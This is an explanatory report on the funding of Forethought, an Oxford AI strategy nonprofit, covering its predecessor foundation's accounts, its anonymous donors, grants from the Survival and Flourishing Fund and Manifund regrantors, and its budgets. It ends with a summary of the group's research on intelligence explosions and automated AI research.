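# How Forethought, the Oxford AI strategy research group, is funded

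## Forethought's origins and the money it launched with

Forethought is a nonprofit research group in Oxford, England, that studies how the world should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. Max Dalton, Will MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Amrit Sidhu-Brar founded it. They began work in mid-2024 and launched publicly in March 2025, with money from two wealthy donors they did not name. The group's best-known papers are about the possibility that AI will sharply speed up AI research and the danger that a few people could use AI to seize power.

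The founders call their subject AI macrostrategy. Macrostrategy is research on which large questions about humanity's long-term prospects matter most and what to do about them. Forethought's version starts from the premise that AI may soon be able to do the work of human researchers and produce a century of technical progress in a few years. MacAskill is a philosopher who co-founded several organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Davidson had written reports on the pace of AI progress at Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025. Dalton is Forethought's director, and Sidhu-Brar runs its operations.

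At the launch, the four founders named two models for what they wanted to build: the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, and the Open Philanthropy team where Davidson had worked. Neither exists any longer, and *Donate*, Forethought's standing appeal for money, gives their absence as a reason to donate. Forethought's *About us* describes the group as a non-profit company funded by "generous donations from private individuals", without giving names or amounts. An unrelated customer-service software company is also called Forethought, and its venture funding is easy to mistake for the group's.

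### The Forethought Foundation, 2018 to 2024

The group took its name and first legal home from an older body, the Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research. MacAskill writes in *Nonprofits* that he directed the foundation from 2018 to 2024. Global priorities research is the academic study of how to use limited resources to improve the world as much as possible. The foundation took a particular interest in longtermism, the view that our actions matter most for their effects on the very distant future.

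In *Announcing the new Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research*, MacAskill (2018) explained that the field needed a second organisation to support academics outside Oxford. The Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford University centre he had helped to found the year before, ran programmes that brought people to Oxford. The foundation's main programme was a fellowship for master's and doctoral students in philosophy and economics, who received £5,000 a year, came to an annual meeting in Oxford and could apply for full funding of their degrees. The foundation had a staff of four, including MacAskill and the assistant director, Laura Pomarius.

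MacAskill aimed to raise £1.5 million for the foundation's first two years and had raised £450,000 by the time of the announcement. The outline budget was £1.12 million to £1.47 million. Most of it, £650,000 to £1 million, was for fellowships, scholarships and small grants, with £300,000 for staff and contractors and £170,000 for rent, travel and other expenses. The budget excluded major research grants because MacAskill expected to recommend those directly to large donors. Some of the money the foundation helped direct may therefore never have appeared in its accounts.

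Two funders published grants to the foundation. EA Funds' *March 2019* (2019) reports a $64,000 grant from a pooled donation fund for effective altruism projects, out of $512,000 divided among ten recipients. The fund's managers argued that academic papers convey an argument more faithfully than talks or blog posts, and that a paper in a leading journal lasts and spreads as other scholars cite it. They accepted that this work is slow and expensive. The foundation still wanted another £400,000 to £800,000 for 2019 and 2020.

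The larger grant came from Open Philanthropy, which recommended £278,488 (about $348,993 at the time) for the foundation's work promoting academic research on global priorities. The same award appears in Good Ventures' *Forethought Foundation*. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, supplies most of the money that Open Philanthropy directs.

These grants were only a small part of the foundation's spending. MacAskill had planned to turn the foundation into an independent UK charity in 2019, but it remained a project of the charity that had incubated it, then called the Centre for Effective Altruism and now Effective Ventures Foundation (UK). As a fiscal sponsor, that charity received gifts, employed staff and filed accounts for projects that were not legal entities themselves. Its accounts give each project a restricted fund, which the charity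 may spend only on that project. The figures below come from the charity's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2024* (2024) and *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* (2025).

| Forethought fund, year to 30 June | Opening balance | Net income | Transfers in | Spending | Closing balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | –£100,741 | £1,542,469 | £1,316,240 | £1,733,458 | £1,024,511 |
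| 2024 | £1,024,511 | –£147,720 | none | £599,532 | £277,259 |
| 2025 | £277,259 | £256,786 | none | £380,550 | £153,495 |

In the year to June 2023, the foundation spent more than MacAskill's 2018 budget had allowed for two years. The trustees did not say who gave the £1.54 million it received, or why the charity moved another £1.32 million into the fund. Open Philanthropy may well have paid for more of this than its published grant suggests, since it gave the charity £39 million that year, but the accounts do not divide that sum by project. The negative income for 2024 is probably due to the way the charity charges its projects for shared services. It books the charge as a reduction of their income, so a project that receives few gifts in a year can show negative income.

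### A new team in an old legal shell

Spending fell by almost two thirds in the year to June 2024, and the foundation also changed direction that year. According to the trustees of Effective Ventures Foundation (UK), the staff did exploratory research on the transition to superintelligent AI and then made it the project's "new central focus". They recruited new team members, including an executive director, and drafted a research agenda. The staff also continued some older work, such as promoting translations of *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill's book on longtermism.

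The founders, however, describe Forethought as a new team and a new project, which they built out of the old foundation to get operations started. When a reader asked at the launch whether the foundation was still operating, the team replied that in most relevant senses it was not. Its fellowships and public presence had ended. The continuity was "mainly legal/administrative", although MacAskill belonged to both and the founders kept the name after considering some 500 others. *Forethought Foundation*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, also states that the foundation shut down in 2024 and warns readers not to confuse it with "Forethought Research".

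The founders' account is the better guide to the research, because a programme of stipends for philosophy and economics students has little in common with a small in-house team writing about AI. The trustees' account is the better guide to the money, because the fund stayed open when the project changed. The £277,259 that remained on 30 June 2024 became the new team's opening balance, a modest sum that it had in addition to its two new backers. The charity kept the foundation's name for the fund and continued to describe its old academic purpose. The fund's income, net of charges, had been negative over the preceding year, so most of the balance was probably money that donors had given for the earlier programme.

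Forethought had to leave the charity because the trustees had decided in November 2023 to move all their projects into independent organisations and eventually wind the charity up. It left on 28 February 2025, shortly before its public launch. According to Effective Ventures Foundation (UK), the team had recruited three people in the preceding eight months and prepared its launch paper, "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion", as well as studies of how an intelligence explosion might unfold, of precedents for governing AI projects internationally, and of AI tools that could help people cope with fast technological change.

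The group's new legal body is very probably Forethought Research, listed in the UK's official company register under *Company Overview for FORETHOUGHT RESEARCH (16156175)*. The company was incorporated on 30 December 2024, two months before the group left its old home, and its name matches the one the EA Forum entry uses for the group. It is a company limited by guarantee, the usual form for a British nonprofit. It has no shareholders, and its members promise a small sum towards its debts if it fails. Its first accounts run to 31 December 2025 and fell due on 30 September 2026. They may reveal little about its funding, because British law lets a small company file a balance sheet without an income statement and does not require a nonprofit to list its donors.

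### What the founders said about money, and what the gifts probably came to

When Forethought launched in March 2025, its founders said that two high-net-worth donors had given them enough to keep a team of the same size going until about March 2026. They did not say how much either donor had given. They were seeking another $1 million to $2 million to help them diversify their funding, hire more researchers more easily and have enough money to operate for two years.

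A year at the launch size cost something like $750,000 to $1 million. If $1 million to $2 million would have paid for roughly a second year and some new hires, then a year at the launch size cost no more than that, and quite possibly no more than $1 million. The accounts give a rough minimum. The Forethought fund spent £380,550 in the year to June 2025, and the group left the charity after eight months of that year. If the whole sum went on running costs in those eight months, the team was spending about £571,000 a year, or $740,000 at $1.30 to the pound. The three recruits joined during the period, so the annual rate must have been somewhat higher by March 2025.

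The gifts also had to cover the months before the launch. Spending up to the end of February 2025 came to about $495,000, of which the inherited balance could have paid about $360,000, leaving about $135,000 to come from new money. Adding the year to March 2026 gives an estimated total for the two gifts of roughly $0.9 million to $1.1 million, or about $2.1 million if a year at the launch size cost as much as $2 million. The estimate would be too low if some of the team's costs fell outside the UK charity's accounts, which is possible because the charity ran a number of its projects jointly with a sister organisation in the United States. It would be too high if the £380,550 included money the charity handed over to the new company when the company left.

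Most of the launch money does not appear in the UK charity's accounts. The fund took in £256,786 during the year, after charges, and held £153,495 at the end of June 2025. At the earlier rate of spending, that balance would have lasted about three months, but the founders had said in March that they could carry on for a year. The rest may have gone straight to the new company or to the American sister charity. It may also have consisted of pledges of future donations, which the charity does not count as income. The charity counts a gift once it is entitled to the money, so a gift promised in instalments would appear only in part.

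When Forethought launched, it was spending at about a third of the rate that the Forethought Foundation had reached two years earlier, and the founders said they meant to stay small and grow slowly. Their plans soon became more expensive. In Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), they asked for $2.4 million to cover a basic budget to June 2027, or $3.9 million with more hiring.

### The two unnamed donors

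A reader of the launch announcement asked the founders why they did not name the two donors. The reader had thought the founders valued transparency, "especially in the AI space rife with conflicts of interest". The team answered other questions in the discussion, about its research agenda and the old foundation, but no answer to this one appears there.

The case for naming the donors rests on what Forethought studies. Its papers consider who should control advanced AI, how governments might oversee the companies that build it and how the leaders of those companies could abuse it. The group says in *Donate* that it also advises staff at frontier AI companies on some of these risks. A donor who owned shares in one of those companies, or in a competitor, would have a financial interest in the group's conclusions. Even if such a donor never interfered, Forethought's staff would know that, with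 two backers and a year of runway, losing either backer could put the organisation in danger. Readers can allow for that only if they know who the donors are.

The worry becomes more pressing as AI companies make their employees and investors rich. A contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* expects historically large increases in the speed and scale of giving to AI safety, and points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have distinctive views about the future of the world. If more of the field's money comes from people with ties to AI companies, an anonymous donor is more likely to have them too.

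Forethought's former parent charity, Effective Ventures Foundation (UK), disclosed its funding more fully. In its accounts for the year to June 2025, it reported £7,076,993 in grants from Open Philanthropy, and its trustees listed dependence on this one funder among the charity's main risks. They also said that one of them, Eli Rose, worked at Open Philanthropy and had significant influence over some of its funding decisions. They disclosed Rose's role under the accounting rules for related parties, which cover people and bodies with close ties to a charity's management but not private donors without such ties.

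The same charity had also received money from the philanthropic foundation of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022. The charity agreed to pay £3,340,021 to settle with the bankruptcy estate, and the Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales, opened an inquiry. In May 2024 the Commission found that the trustees had acted diligently and met their legal duties. Because outsiders could see the connection with FTX, they could judge how far the charity was exposed, which they cannot do when a donor is unnamed.

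Donors can also have good reasons to stay anonymous. People known to be generous get many requests for money, and some prefer on principle to give without credit. A donor who has dealings with a government might not want to be known for funding research on coups and automated armies. British law lets the donor and the recipient decide whether a gift is anonymous. Forethought's founders mentioned no institutional funder at the launch, and they may have had to choose between accepting anonymous money and having much less. Some common ways of giving hide the donor's identity anyway. Forethought now accepts gifts through the donation platforms Giving What We Can and Every.org, and from donor-advised funds, which are accounts at an intermediary charity from which the holder recommends grants. In the United States, the intermediary must publish where the grants went, but not which account holder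 recommended them.

Defenders of anonymity can also argue that because Forethought publishes its work, anyone can test a paper's model or reasoning without knowing who paid for it. This defence is weaker for macrostrategy, where much of the work is deciding which questions deserve attention. A funder's interests, if they had an effect, might well lead the group to leave a subject out, and readers couldn't detect that by checking the papers it did publish.

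But readers need to know only the donors' interests, which the founders could have disclosed without naming them. They could have said whether either donor worked for, invested in or competed with an AI company. That would have answered most of the objection with little loss of privacy.

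## Donors, endorsements and budgets since the launch

By the end of 2025, Forethought had raised far more than the $1 million to $2 million it sought at its launch. In a late 2025 funding application on the donation platform Manifund, Forethought reported raising $5.2 million in the previous 12 months from "a combination of private donors and institutions". That total may include some of the launch gifts.

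Forethought did not name these donors or say how much came from institutions, and its website mentions only private individuals. One institutional award from 2025 is public. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $103,000 for Forethought, equal to 2% of the $5.2 million. The website is therefore roughly right if other institutions also gave little.

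When Forethought appealed for more money on 21 November 2025, its director, Dalton, described the donors it relies on. He said that because the work is unusual, Forethought mostly approaches private donors who already share its outlook, and that they do not give enough to fill the funding gap easily. He called the group a good but high-variance bet. It was young, a few successes would account for most of its value, and he saw no clear way to estimate its cost-effectiveness. Forethought also wanted money with few restrictions, for research whose focus might change, so donors who agreed were relying heavily on their trust in the team.

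### Two endorsements and one refusal

Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors and runs its own grant funds, evaluated Forethought and recommended it to donors in their networks. They are among the largest funders of AI safety. The *AI safety funder bulletin* puts their 2025 AI safety giving at $400 million and $60 million, respectively. Forethought's larger request, $3.9 million, was about 1% of Coefficient Giving's figure.

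Coefficient Giving nevertheless did not fill the gap, because most of the money it directs belongs to Good Ventures. *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025*, which Coefficient Giving published under its former name, Open Philanthropy, explains how the two became more separate. Good Ventures was nearing the rate of spending at which its founders would give away their fortune in their lifetimes, and Open Philanthropy began working seriously with other funders. After that, Coefficient Giving could recommend a group that Good Ventures did not fund.

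When a reader asked why this had happened to Forethought, Dalton replied that Coefficient Giving remained keen to recommend the group but had recently confirmed with Good Ventures that Forethought did not fit the foundation's "specific preferences at the moment". Dalton could not explain Good Ventures' reasons, but noted that they had not changed Coefficient Giving's decision to recommend Forethought to others. Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher who later funded the group, similarly wrote in a comment on the Manifund application that Open Philanthropy still endorsed Forethought but could not give to it directly, for reasons he did not consider particularly important.

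Good Ventures has not publicly explained this decision. It did explain an earlier decision to stop funding a handful of sub-causes, as Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Open Philanthropy, reported in *An update from Good Ventures* (2024). The sub-causes included farmed invertebrates, wild animals and digital minds (the possible moral status of AI systems), and together made up less than 5% of the foundation's annual giving. Good Ventures wrote that working in so many areas had stretched its leaders too thin, and that they wanted to concentrate on strategies they felt more committed to. It stressed that the decision was its own, not that of Open Philanthropy's staff, and was not a judgement on the value of the work.

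On 1 October 2025, in a follow-up to *An update from Good Ventures*, Berger announced that the foundation had relaxed some of these limits. It would now consider recommendations case by case in a few more areas, such as macrostrategy and futurism, which is Forethought's field. Seven weeks later, Dalton described the refusal as recent. Good Ventures may have turned Forethought down after reopening the field, in which case a general ban on macrostrategy cannot have been the reason. But the order of events is uncertain, and "specific preferences" could refer to the subject, the people or the risk to the foundation's reputation.

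It is also unclear how much money the two endorsements brought in. Longview does most of its work privately. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund*, Longview closed that fund to focus on its strength, advising major donors. The fund had been open to any donor until it closed in 2026. If a major donor gave to Forethought on Longview's advice, the gift might not appear in any public list. Giving What We Can also has a page for Forethought, but it is not a third endorsement because, as *Forethought* states, the platform does not evaluate individual charities.

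### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's $103,000

The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger, was one of the twelve evaluators, whom the fund calls recommenders, in the 2025 round. He writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Mowshowitz, 2025) that Tallinn set up the fund largely to avoid making donation decisions himself, so that the people he talked to would not keep trying to raise money from him.

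The fund's method is called the S-Process, short for "simulation process". For each applicant, a recommender enters a curve showing how valuable another dollar would be at each level of funding. The curve normally falls as the applicant gets more. Tallinn enters similar curves showing how much he values letting each recommender direct another dollar. Software then simulates the recommenders taking turns to hand out money, with each putting the next portion where they estimate it would do the most good. For example, if a recommender values the first $50,000 for one group most, but would then rather start funding a second group than give the first any more, that recommender's money goes to the first group until it has $50,000, and then to the second. At the end, Tallinn can adjust the amounts.

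In 2025 the recommenders worked in three tracks: a main track of six people and two specialised tracks, Freedom and Fairness, of three people each. The fund also created a simulated recommender, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, by averaging all twelve people's estimates with equal weight. An applicant's total was the sum of the amounts from the three tracks and the simulated recommender.

| Source of recommendation | For Forethought | For all applicants | Forethought's share |
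|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $66,000 | $14.97 million | 0.44% |
| Freedom Track | $6,000 | $13.99 million | 0.04% |
| Fairness Track | $17,000 | $1.80 million | 0.94% |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | $14,000 | $3.58 million | 0.39% |
| Total | $103,000 | $34.33 million | 0.30% |

The fund had already awarded Forethought $40,000 of the recommended $103,000 as a Speculation Grant, an advance that it can make before a round ends. The fund deducts the advance from the final recommendation if the recommendation is larger, so Forethought was due another $63,000.

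The S-Process favours applicants that at least one recommender is excited about over those that everyone mildly likes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group in California, got a recommendation of $1,607,000, of which all but $46,000 came from the Freedom Track. No recommender seems to have been that excited about Forethought. The same may have been true of its field, since the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, a separate organisation, got a recommendation of only $60,000. But a small award is weak evidence that the recommenders thought poorly of Forethought. Mowshowitz writes that they were very short of time and that he could not seriously investigate every promising application. Some recommenders may also have expected Forethought to find money elsewhere.

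A simulation the Survival and Flourishing Fund published later, *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), makes the result look better for Forethought. Forethought would have received an extra $80,000 if the fund had distributed another $5 million, and an extra $170,000 if it had distributed another $15 million. The organisers allocated the first $5 million using Tallinn's own curves for the recommenders. Those curves ended there, so the organisers divided the other $10 million among the recommenders in proportion to his preferences in the actual round. Forethought's share of the first extra $5 million would have been 1.6%, about five times its share of the money actually distributed. Several recommenders, or one with a lot of money to direct, had evidently placed it just below the cut-off.

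### Five Manifund regrantors

Manifund gives budgets to people it calls regrantors, who decide which grants to make. The money comes from donors who have agreed to delegate that choice. Manifund can veto a grant but defers strongly to the regrantor, and it publishes the regrantor's name, the amount and any written reasons. Readers can therefore see who chose Forethought, but not which donors supplied the money.

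Five regrantors gave Forethought a total of $365,000, which Manifund recorded in February 2026. Nanda gave $200,000, Ethan Perez $100,000, Alexandra Bates $50,000, Lauren Mangla $10,000 and Ryan Kidd $5,000. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* ranks Forethought as the largest project of the 2025 grant cycle, with 18% of the $2.0 million that regrantors awarded. The next largest received $150,000. No one else gave to Forethought through Manifund.

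The grant was unusual for Manifund, which encourages its regrantors to make small, fast grants and assumes that bigger funders already know about any organisation that has raised more than $1 million. Nanda had invited Forethought to apply, but he was unsure whether a regrantor should fund it. He went ahead because other grantmakers told him that large donors were unlikely to fill its funding gap, and because Open Philanthropy and Longview both spoke well of the group.

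Nanda saw Forethought's job as high-level strategic thinking, such as working out which questions people are missing, what to prioritise and what mistakes they are making. He thought this kind of work had a fantastic track record and that Forethought had very capable people to do it. Its research on AI-enabled coups, in which a small group uses AI to seize power, seemed to have had some influence. Important people at Anthropic and Google DeepMind thought highly of the team.

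He also had doubts. He had not engaged much with Forethought's research himself, and described the grant as less a personal endorsement than something that "just seems obviously reasonable", given that several people he respected thought well of the group. He was not confident that such research could still make a large difference. Forethought also had enough money to survive without his grant, which would help it grow quickly and more comfortably. He had found nothing better to spend his budget on, though he called that a fairly marginal factor.

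Nanda answered the worry about need by saying that a donor should not insist on being the donor of last resort. Mowshowitz makes the same point more generally, arguing that if donors fund only what would otherwise collapse, charities have a reason to put their best work in danger. This is a good reason to fund a healthy organisation, but it does not show that the extra money will achieve much.

Perez and Bates gave shorter explanations. Perez, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that Forethought had been among the biggest influences on his research and had raised areas that he and some collaborators had not considered or prioritised. His account is more informative than Bates's because he was reporting on work he had used. Bates praised the group's work on AI futures and strategy and thought it was somewhat short of money.

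In 2026 a commenter on the same page, citing the millions raised, asked which independently verifiable outcomes would show that the research was working, and which findings would convince Forethought that a major part of its agenda was wrong. No one has answered on the page. The regrantors don't address these questions in their published reasons either, which rest on the quality of the team and its influence on other researchers.

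### The 2026 budget

Forethought drew up two budgets for 2026, a baseline and an expansion with about three more staff. It already had enough money to fund the baseline plan until mid-December 2026. The first four rows of the table come from Forethought's fundraising page or from dividing figures given there, and the last row is an estimate.

| | Baseline | Expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Budget for 2026 | $4.1 million | $5.1 million |
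| Full-time-equivalent staff | 12.93 | 16.02 |
| Average spending per month in 2026 | $342,000 | $425,000 |
| Extra money sought, to reach June 2027 | $2.4 million | $3.9 million |
| Implied spending per month in early 2027 | about $370,000 | about $450,000 |

Both budgets come to about $320,000 per full-time post, which covers overheads and programme expenses as well as salaries. For example, Forethought wanted to spend more on fellowships and events, and to support some researchers it did not hire.

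Forethought had enough money to last until mid-December on the baseline budget, so it must have had about $3.9 million for 2026 in hand or promised. It then needed about $0.2 million to finish the year, which leaves $2.2 million of the $2.4 million request for the first six months of 2027, or about $370,000 a month. On the expansion budget, it needed $1.2 million to finish 2026, which leaves $2.7 million of the expansion request for the next six months, or about $450,000 a month. Both rates are above the 2026 averages because Forethought assumed that it would keep spending at the rate it reached at the end of 2026, after a year of hiring.

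The $3.9 million in hand was three quarters of what Forethought had raised in the preceding 12 months. As Nanda had noticed, the group was already financially comfortable when it asked for more money. It asked because a hiring round had gone well. It expected to hire at least three researchers and thought it might want more than it could afford.

Grants from publicly named donors are small compared with these budgets, and unnamed donors were paying for nearly everything else. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's $103,000 would pay for about nine days of the baseline plan in 2026, and the Manifund grants would pay for about a month.

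### Ties between Forethought and its endorsers

Several of Forethought's endorsers had some connection with it. Zach Freitas-Groff, the Longview programme officer whose praise Forethought quotes on its donation page, received support from the old Forethought Foundation during his economics doctorate at Stanford. Fin Moorhouse, a Forethought researcher, worked at Longview before joining, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Fin Moorhouse*. Joe Carlsmith, who calls Forethought the best institution of its kind, was a colleague of Davidson at Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic. Kidd co-directs MATS, a training programme where Forethought staff mentor AI safety researchers.

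Nanda and Perez work for companies whose conduct Forethought studies and whose staff it advises. But the money they granted came from Manifund's donors, and nothing suggests that Google DeepMind or Anthropic took part in the decision. Researchers at AI companies are also well placed to judge whether Forethought's advice is useful there. Still, a group that depends on the good opinion of these researchers may find it harder to publish something their employers would dislike.

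The other ties also do not suggest that anyone acted improperly. Few people work on macrostrategy, and those able to judge it have usually studied, worked or applied for money alongside the people they judge. A student grant from a programme that has since closed gives Freitas-Groff no financial stake in Forethought. Connections also did not guarantee money, since Good Ventures declined to fund Forethought even though Davidson had worked for its main adviser.

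The ties make the endorsements less independent than a donor might assume from their number. Nanda relied partly on what Open Philanthropy and Longview had told him, and on the opinions of people he respected. If those people had also listened to the same two grantmakers, a donor who counted each opinion separately would be counting one judgement several times. Coefficient Giving and Longview could reduce this problem by publishing their evaluations, which would let donors check the reasons themselves.

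### What is known about 2026

Forethought does not appear to have published the result of its appeal, and no new grant to it has become public since the Manifund awards. By contrast, MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that its winter appeal raised $3,402,437 against a goal of $6 million, and names Moskovitz, of Good Ventures, as the donor of a further $10 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million in its 2026 round and to announce recommendations in the autumn, but no award to Forethought from that round was public by early December.

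The mid-December 2026 date describes Forethought's position in November 2025, before the Manifund grants and any private gifts that followed. Those grants alone would carry the baseline plan into January 2027, so the missing result does not mean that the money ran out. Forethought was still releasing work in October 2026, when it published *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures*, a podcast episode in which MacAskill and his colleague Mia Taylor discuss how donors should spend money during and after an intelligence explosion. In November its website listed 14 team members, which is between the staffing levels of the two budgets, although the comparison is rough because a part-time employee counts as less than one full-time post.

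## The research on intelligence explosions

The research these donors paid for starts from the idea of an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems take over AI researchers' work and AI progress speeds up sharply as a result. Forethought published its two main papers on the subject in early 2025. In one, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse described how such a period would affect politics and the rest of science. In the other, Davidson and Daniel Eth examined whether AI could keep speeding up its own development without more computer chips.

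### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) begin *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* by comparing two growth rates. The research effort of the world's human scientists grows by less than 5% a year, while the amount of thinking that AI systems could do has, they estimate, been growing about 25-fold a year. They get this figure by multiplying a roughly 2.5-fold yearly increase in the computing power available for running AI models by a roughly tenfold yearly fall in the cost of running a model of a given ability. When OpenAI released GPT-3.5 in late 2022, a million tokens (pieces of words) cost $20. By early 2025, the same number of tokens from a better model cost about $0.04.

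This growth barely affects total research effort while AI can do little research by itself, but it matters much more once AI's effort rivals that of humans. If the two were equal at the start of a year and the trends held, the total would be about 13 times as large by the end. MacAskill and Moorhouse think 25-fold growth is probably an underestimate, because developers could use their gains to build smarter AI researchers instead of more of them.

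Research progress grows more slowly than the amount of thinking, because experiments also need equipment and physical work. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a formula that gives thinking a weight of 0.7, based on labour's share of research spending, and physical inputs a weight of 0.3. With those weights, a thousandfold increase in thinking and no new equipment would raise research effort about 126-fold. This estimate is generous to AI, because the formula lets thinking replace experiments without limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics and computer science to advance much faster than particle physics or drug development.

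MacAskill and Moorhouse expect roughly a century's worth of technological progress in a decade if AI becomes a real substitute for human researchers. Their conclusion doesn't depend on AI improving itself, and they expect it to hold even if developers stop adding computing power and algorithms improve more slowly than they do now.

To show why the pace matters, they imagine the century from 1925 to 2025 compressed into a decade. In that decade, the first test of an atomic bomb comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Technology would speed up more than human deliberation, so they also imagine the century unfolding at its original pace, with people awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

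MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that superintelligence raises several challenges besides alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Much earlier writing treated alignment as the challenge that decides everything else. Even with alignment solved, they argue, a small group might use AI to seize power, and new weapons could include engineered diseases and drone swarms. Governments would have to decide what rights, if any, digital minds should have, and who may claim resources in space. AI could also make public debate much better or much worse.

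MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that people with an aligned superintelligence could ask it to solve some of these problems, but point out that others would arrive before a superintelligence did. Some solutions would also stop being available. For example, countries and companies may agree to share power while nobody knows who will come out ahead, but the eventual leader would have less reason to agree afterwards. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want governments to spread data centres and chip production across democratic countries, start designing laws for digital minds and space, and remove rules that would needlessly stop officials from using advanced AI.

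### When AI improves AI on the same chips

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson address the question that MacAskill and Moorhouse did not need to answer. The paper assumes that AI can do all AI research and development. Better algorithms would then let the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, which would find still better algorithms.

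This feedback loop does not necessarily make progress accelerate. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives the example of a feedback loop in the ordinary economy, where people use goods and services to build more machines, which produce more goods and services. Progress accelerates only if each doubling takes less time than the one before. In AI research, the growing number of AI researchers speeds up progress, but the easiest discoveries come first, so each further improvement takes more work.

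The balance depends on r, the number of times software efficiency (how much AI work the same chips can do) doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If r is 1.2, efficiency doubles each time total research grows by a factor of 2^(1/1.2), or about 1.78. Each doubling therefore needs 1.78 times as much new research as the last one. But there are now twice as many AI researchers to do it, so it takes 1.78 ÷ 2, or 89%, as long.

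In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes 12 months.

| r | Second doubling | Third doubling | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 14.3 months | 17.0 months | 57 months |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.2 | 10.7 months | 9.5 months | 4.2 months |
| 2.4 | 8.0 months | 5.3 months | about 10 days |

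At r = 0.8, AI is still improving AI, but more and more slowly. At r = 1.2, progress accelerates, though it takes more than four years for the doubling time to fall by half. At r = 2.4, infinitely many doublings would fit into about three years. That is impossible, so r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits. If r is above 1 when AI takes over the research, progress would accelerate at first, but we can't tell from that alone how far it would go.

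### Estimating r

Eth and Davidson concluded from past progress in AI algorithms that the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns, but the data don't settle whether it would. Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, written for the research group Epoch AI. Their central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% intervals for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09) and reinforcement learning (0.38 to 2.71) included values below and above 1. Only the interval for language models (1.07 to 3.21) was entirely above 1.

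Nobody has a direct measure of research effort, so Ho and Whitfill used the number of papers published in each field. This leaves out ideas borrowed from other fields, such as the way language models connect their layers, which came largely from computer vision. Counting a company's researchers instead has a similar defect, because companies also use academic work. If the omitted research grew more slowly than the counted research, the true r would be higher than the estimate.

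Ho and Whitfill also tried figures from OpenAI for 2022 to 2025. They put the continuous annual growth rate at 1.3 for spending on computing power, 0.85 for staff and 1.1 for software efficiency. If computing power counts for two thirds of research input and staff for one third, r comes to about 0.96, so switching to an equally reasonable measure of effort is enough to move the central estimate below the threshold.

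Davidson and Eth addressed these doubts in a later paper they co-wrote, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which lists reasons why r might be higher or lower than the estimates. It might be higher because most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's main training run, and because a more brilliant researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones. On the other hand, developers found past improvements while their computing power was growing quickly. Some algorithms work well only at large scale, so some of the apparent improvement in software may have come from more chips. In that case, r would be lower if the number of chips stayed fixed.

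Taking Ho and Whitfill's central estimates at face value, Chan and colleagues calculate that the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about 17 months of full automation. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, and each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. For the same r, about 1.39, the formula behind the table gives 82%. Their figure is lower because they assume, based on averages of Ho and Whitfill's estimates, that doubling the number of researchers working at once more than doubles the work done. But they also warn that extra researchers may duplicate each other's work. If doubling the researchers only doubled the work, the tenfold increase would take about 23 months.

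### Whether experiments would hold progress back

The strongest objection is that a lack of computing power could limit progress. Researchers have to test their ideas by training models, and the number of chips stays the same in a software intelligence explosion, so a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily research labour can replace computing power. Their first model suggested that labour can replace it easily, which would allow an intelligence explosion. Their second model included the growing amount of computing power that frontier experiments need as the largest AI models grow. In that model, labour could hardly replace computing power, so extra researchers would achieve little without more chips. They warned that they had limited data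 on wages and research computing.

Better software does not automatically remove this obstacle. It reduces the compute a given experiment needs, but it also makes the largest training runs more effective, so an experiment at a fixed fraction of frontier scale still uses the same fraction of the chips. Learning more from small experiments would help. Eth and Davidson argued that such workarounds were possible, and Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already predict some results from very small training runs. They also concede that small runs may provide little information about the largest models, and they call the evidence mixed.

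Ho and Whitfill also considered a milder bottleneck, in which labour can partly replace computing power and computing power counts for two thirds of research input. Extra AI researchers would then have only a third of the effect, which would put all the estimates of r below 1. In the example with r = 1.2, doubling the number of AI researchers would raise research effort by only 26%, and the doubling after the 12-month one would take 17 months instead of 10.7.

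Time is another constraint, since a large training run can take three months or more. Eth and Davidson thought developers could get around this too. For example, they could repeatedly improve an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch, though nobody has measured how well that would work.

### How fast and how far

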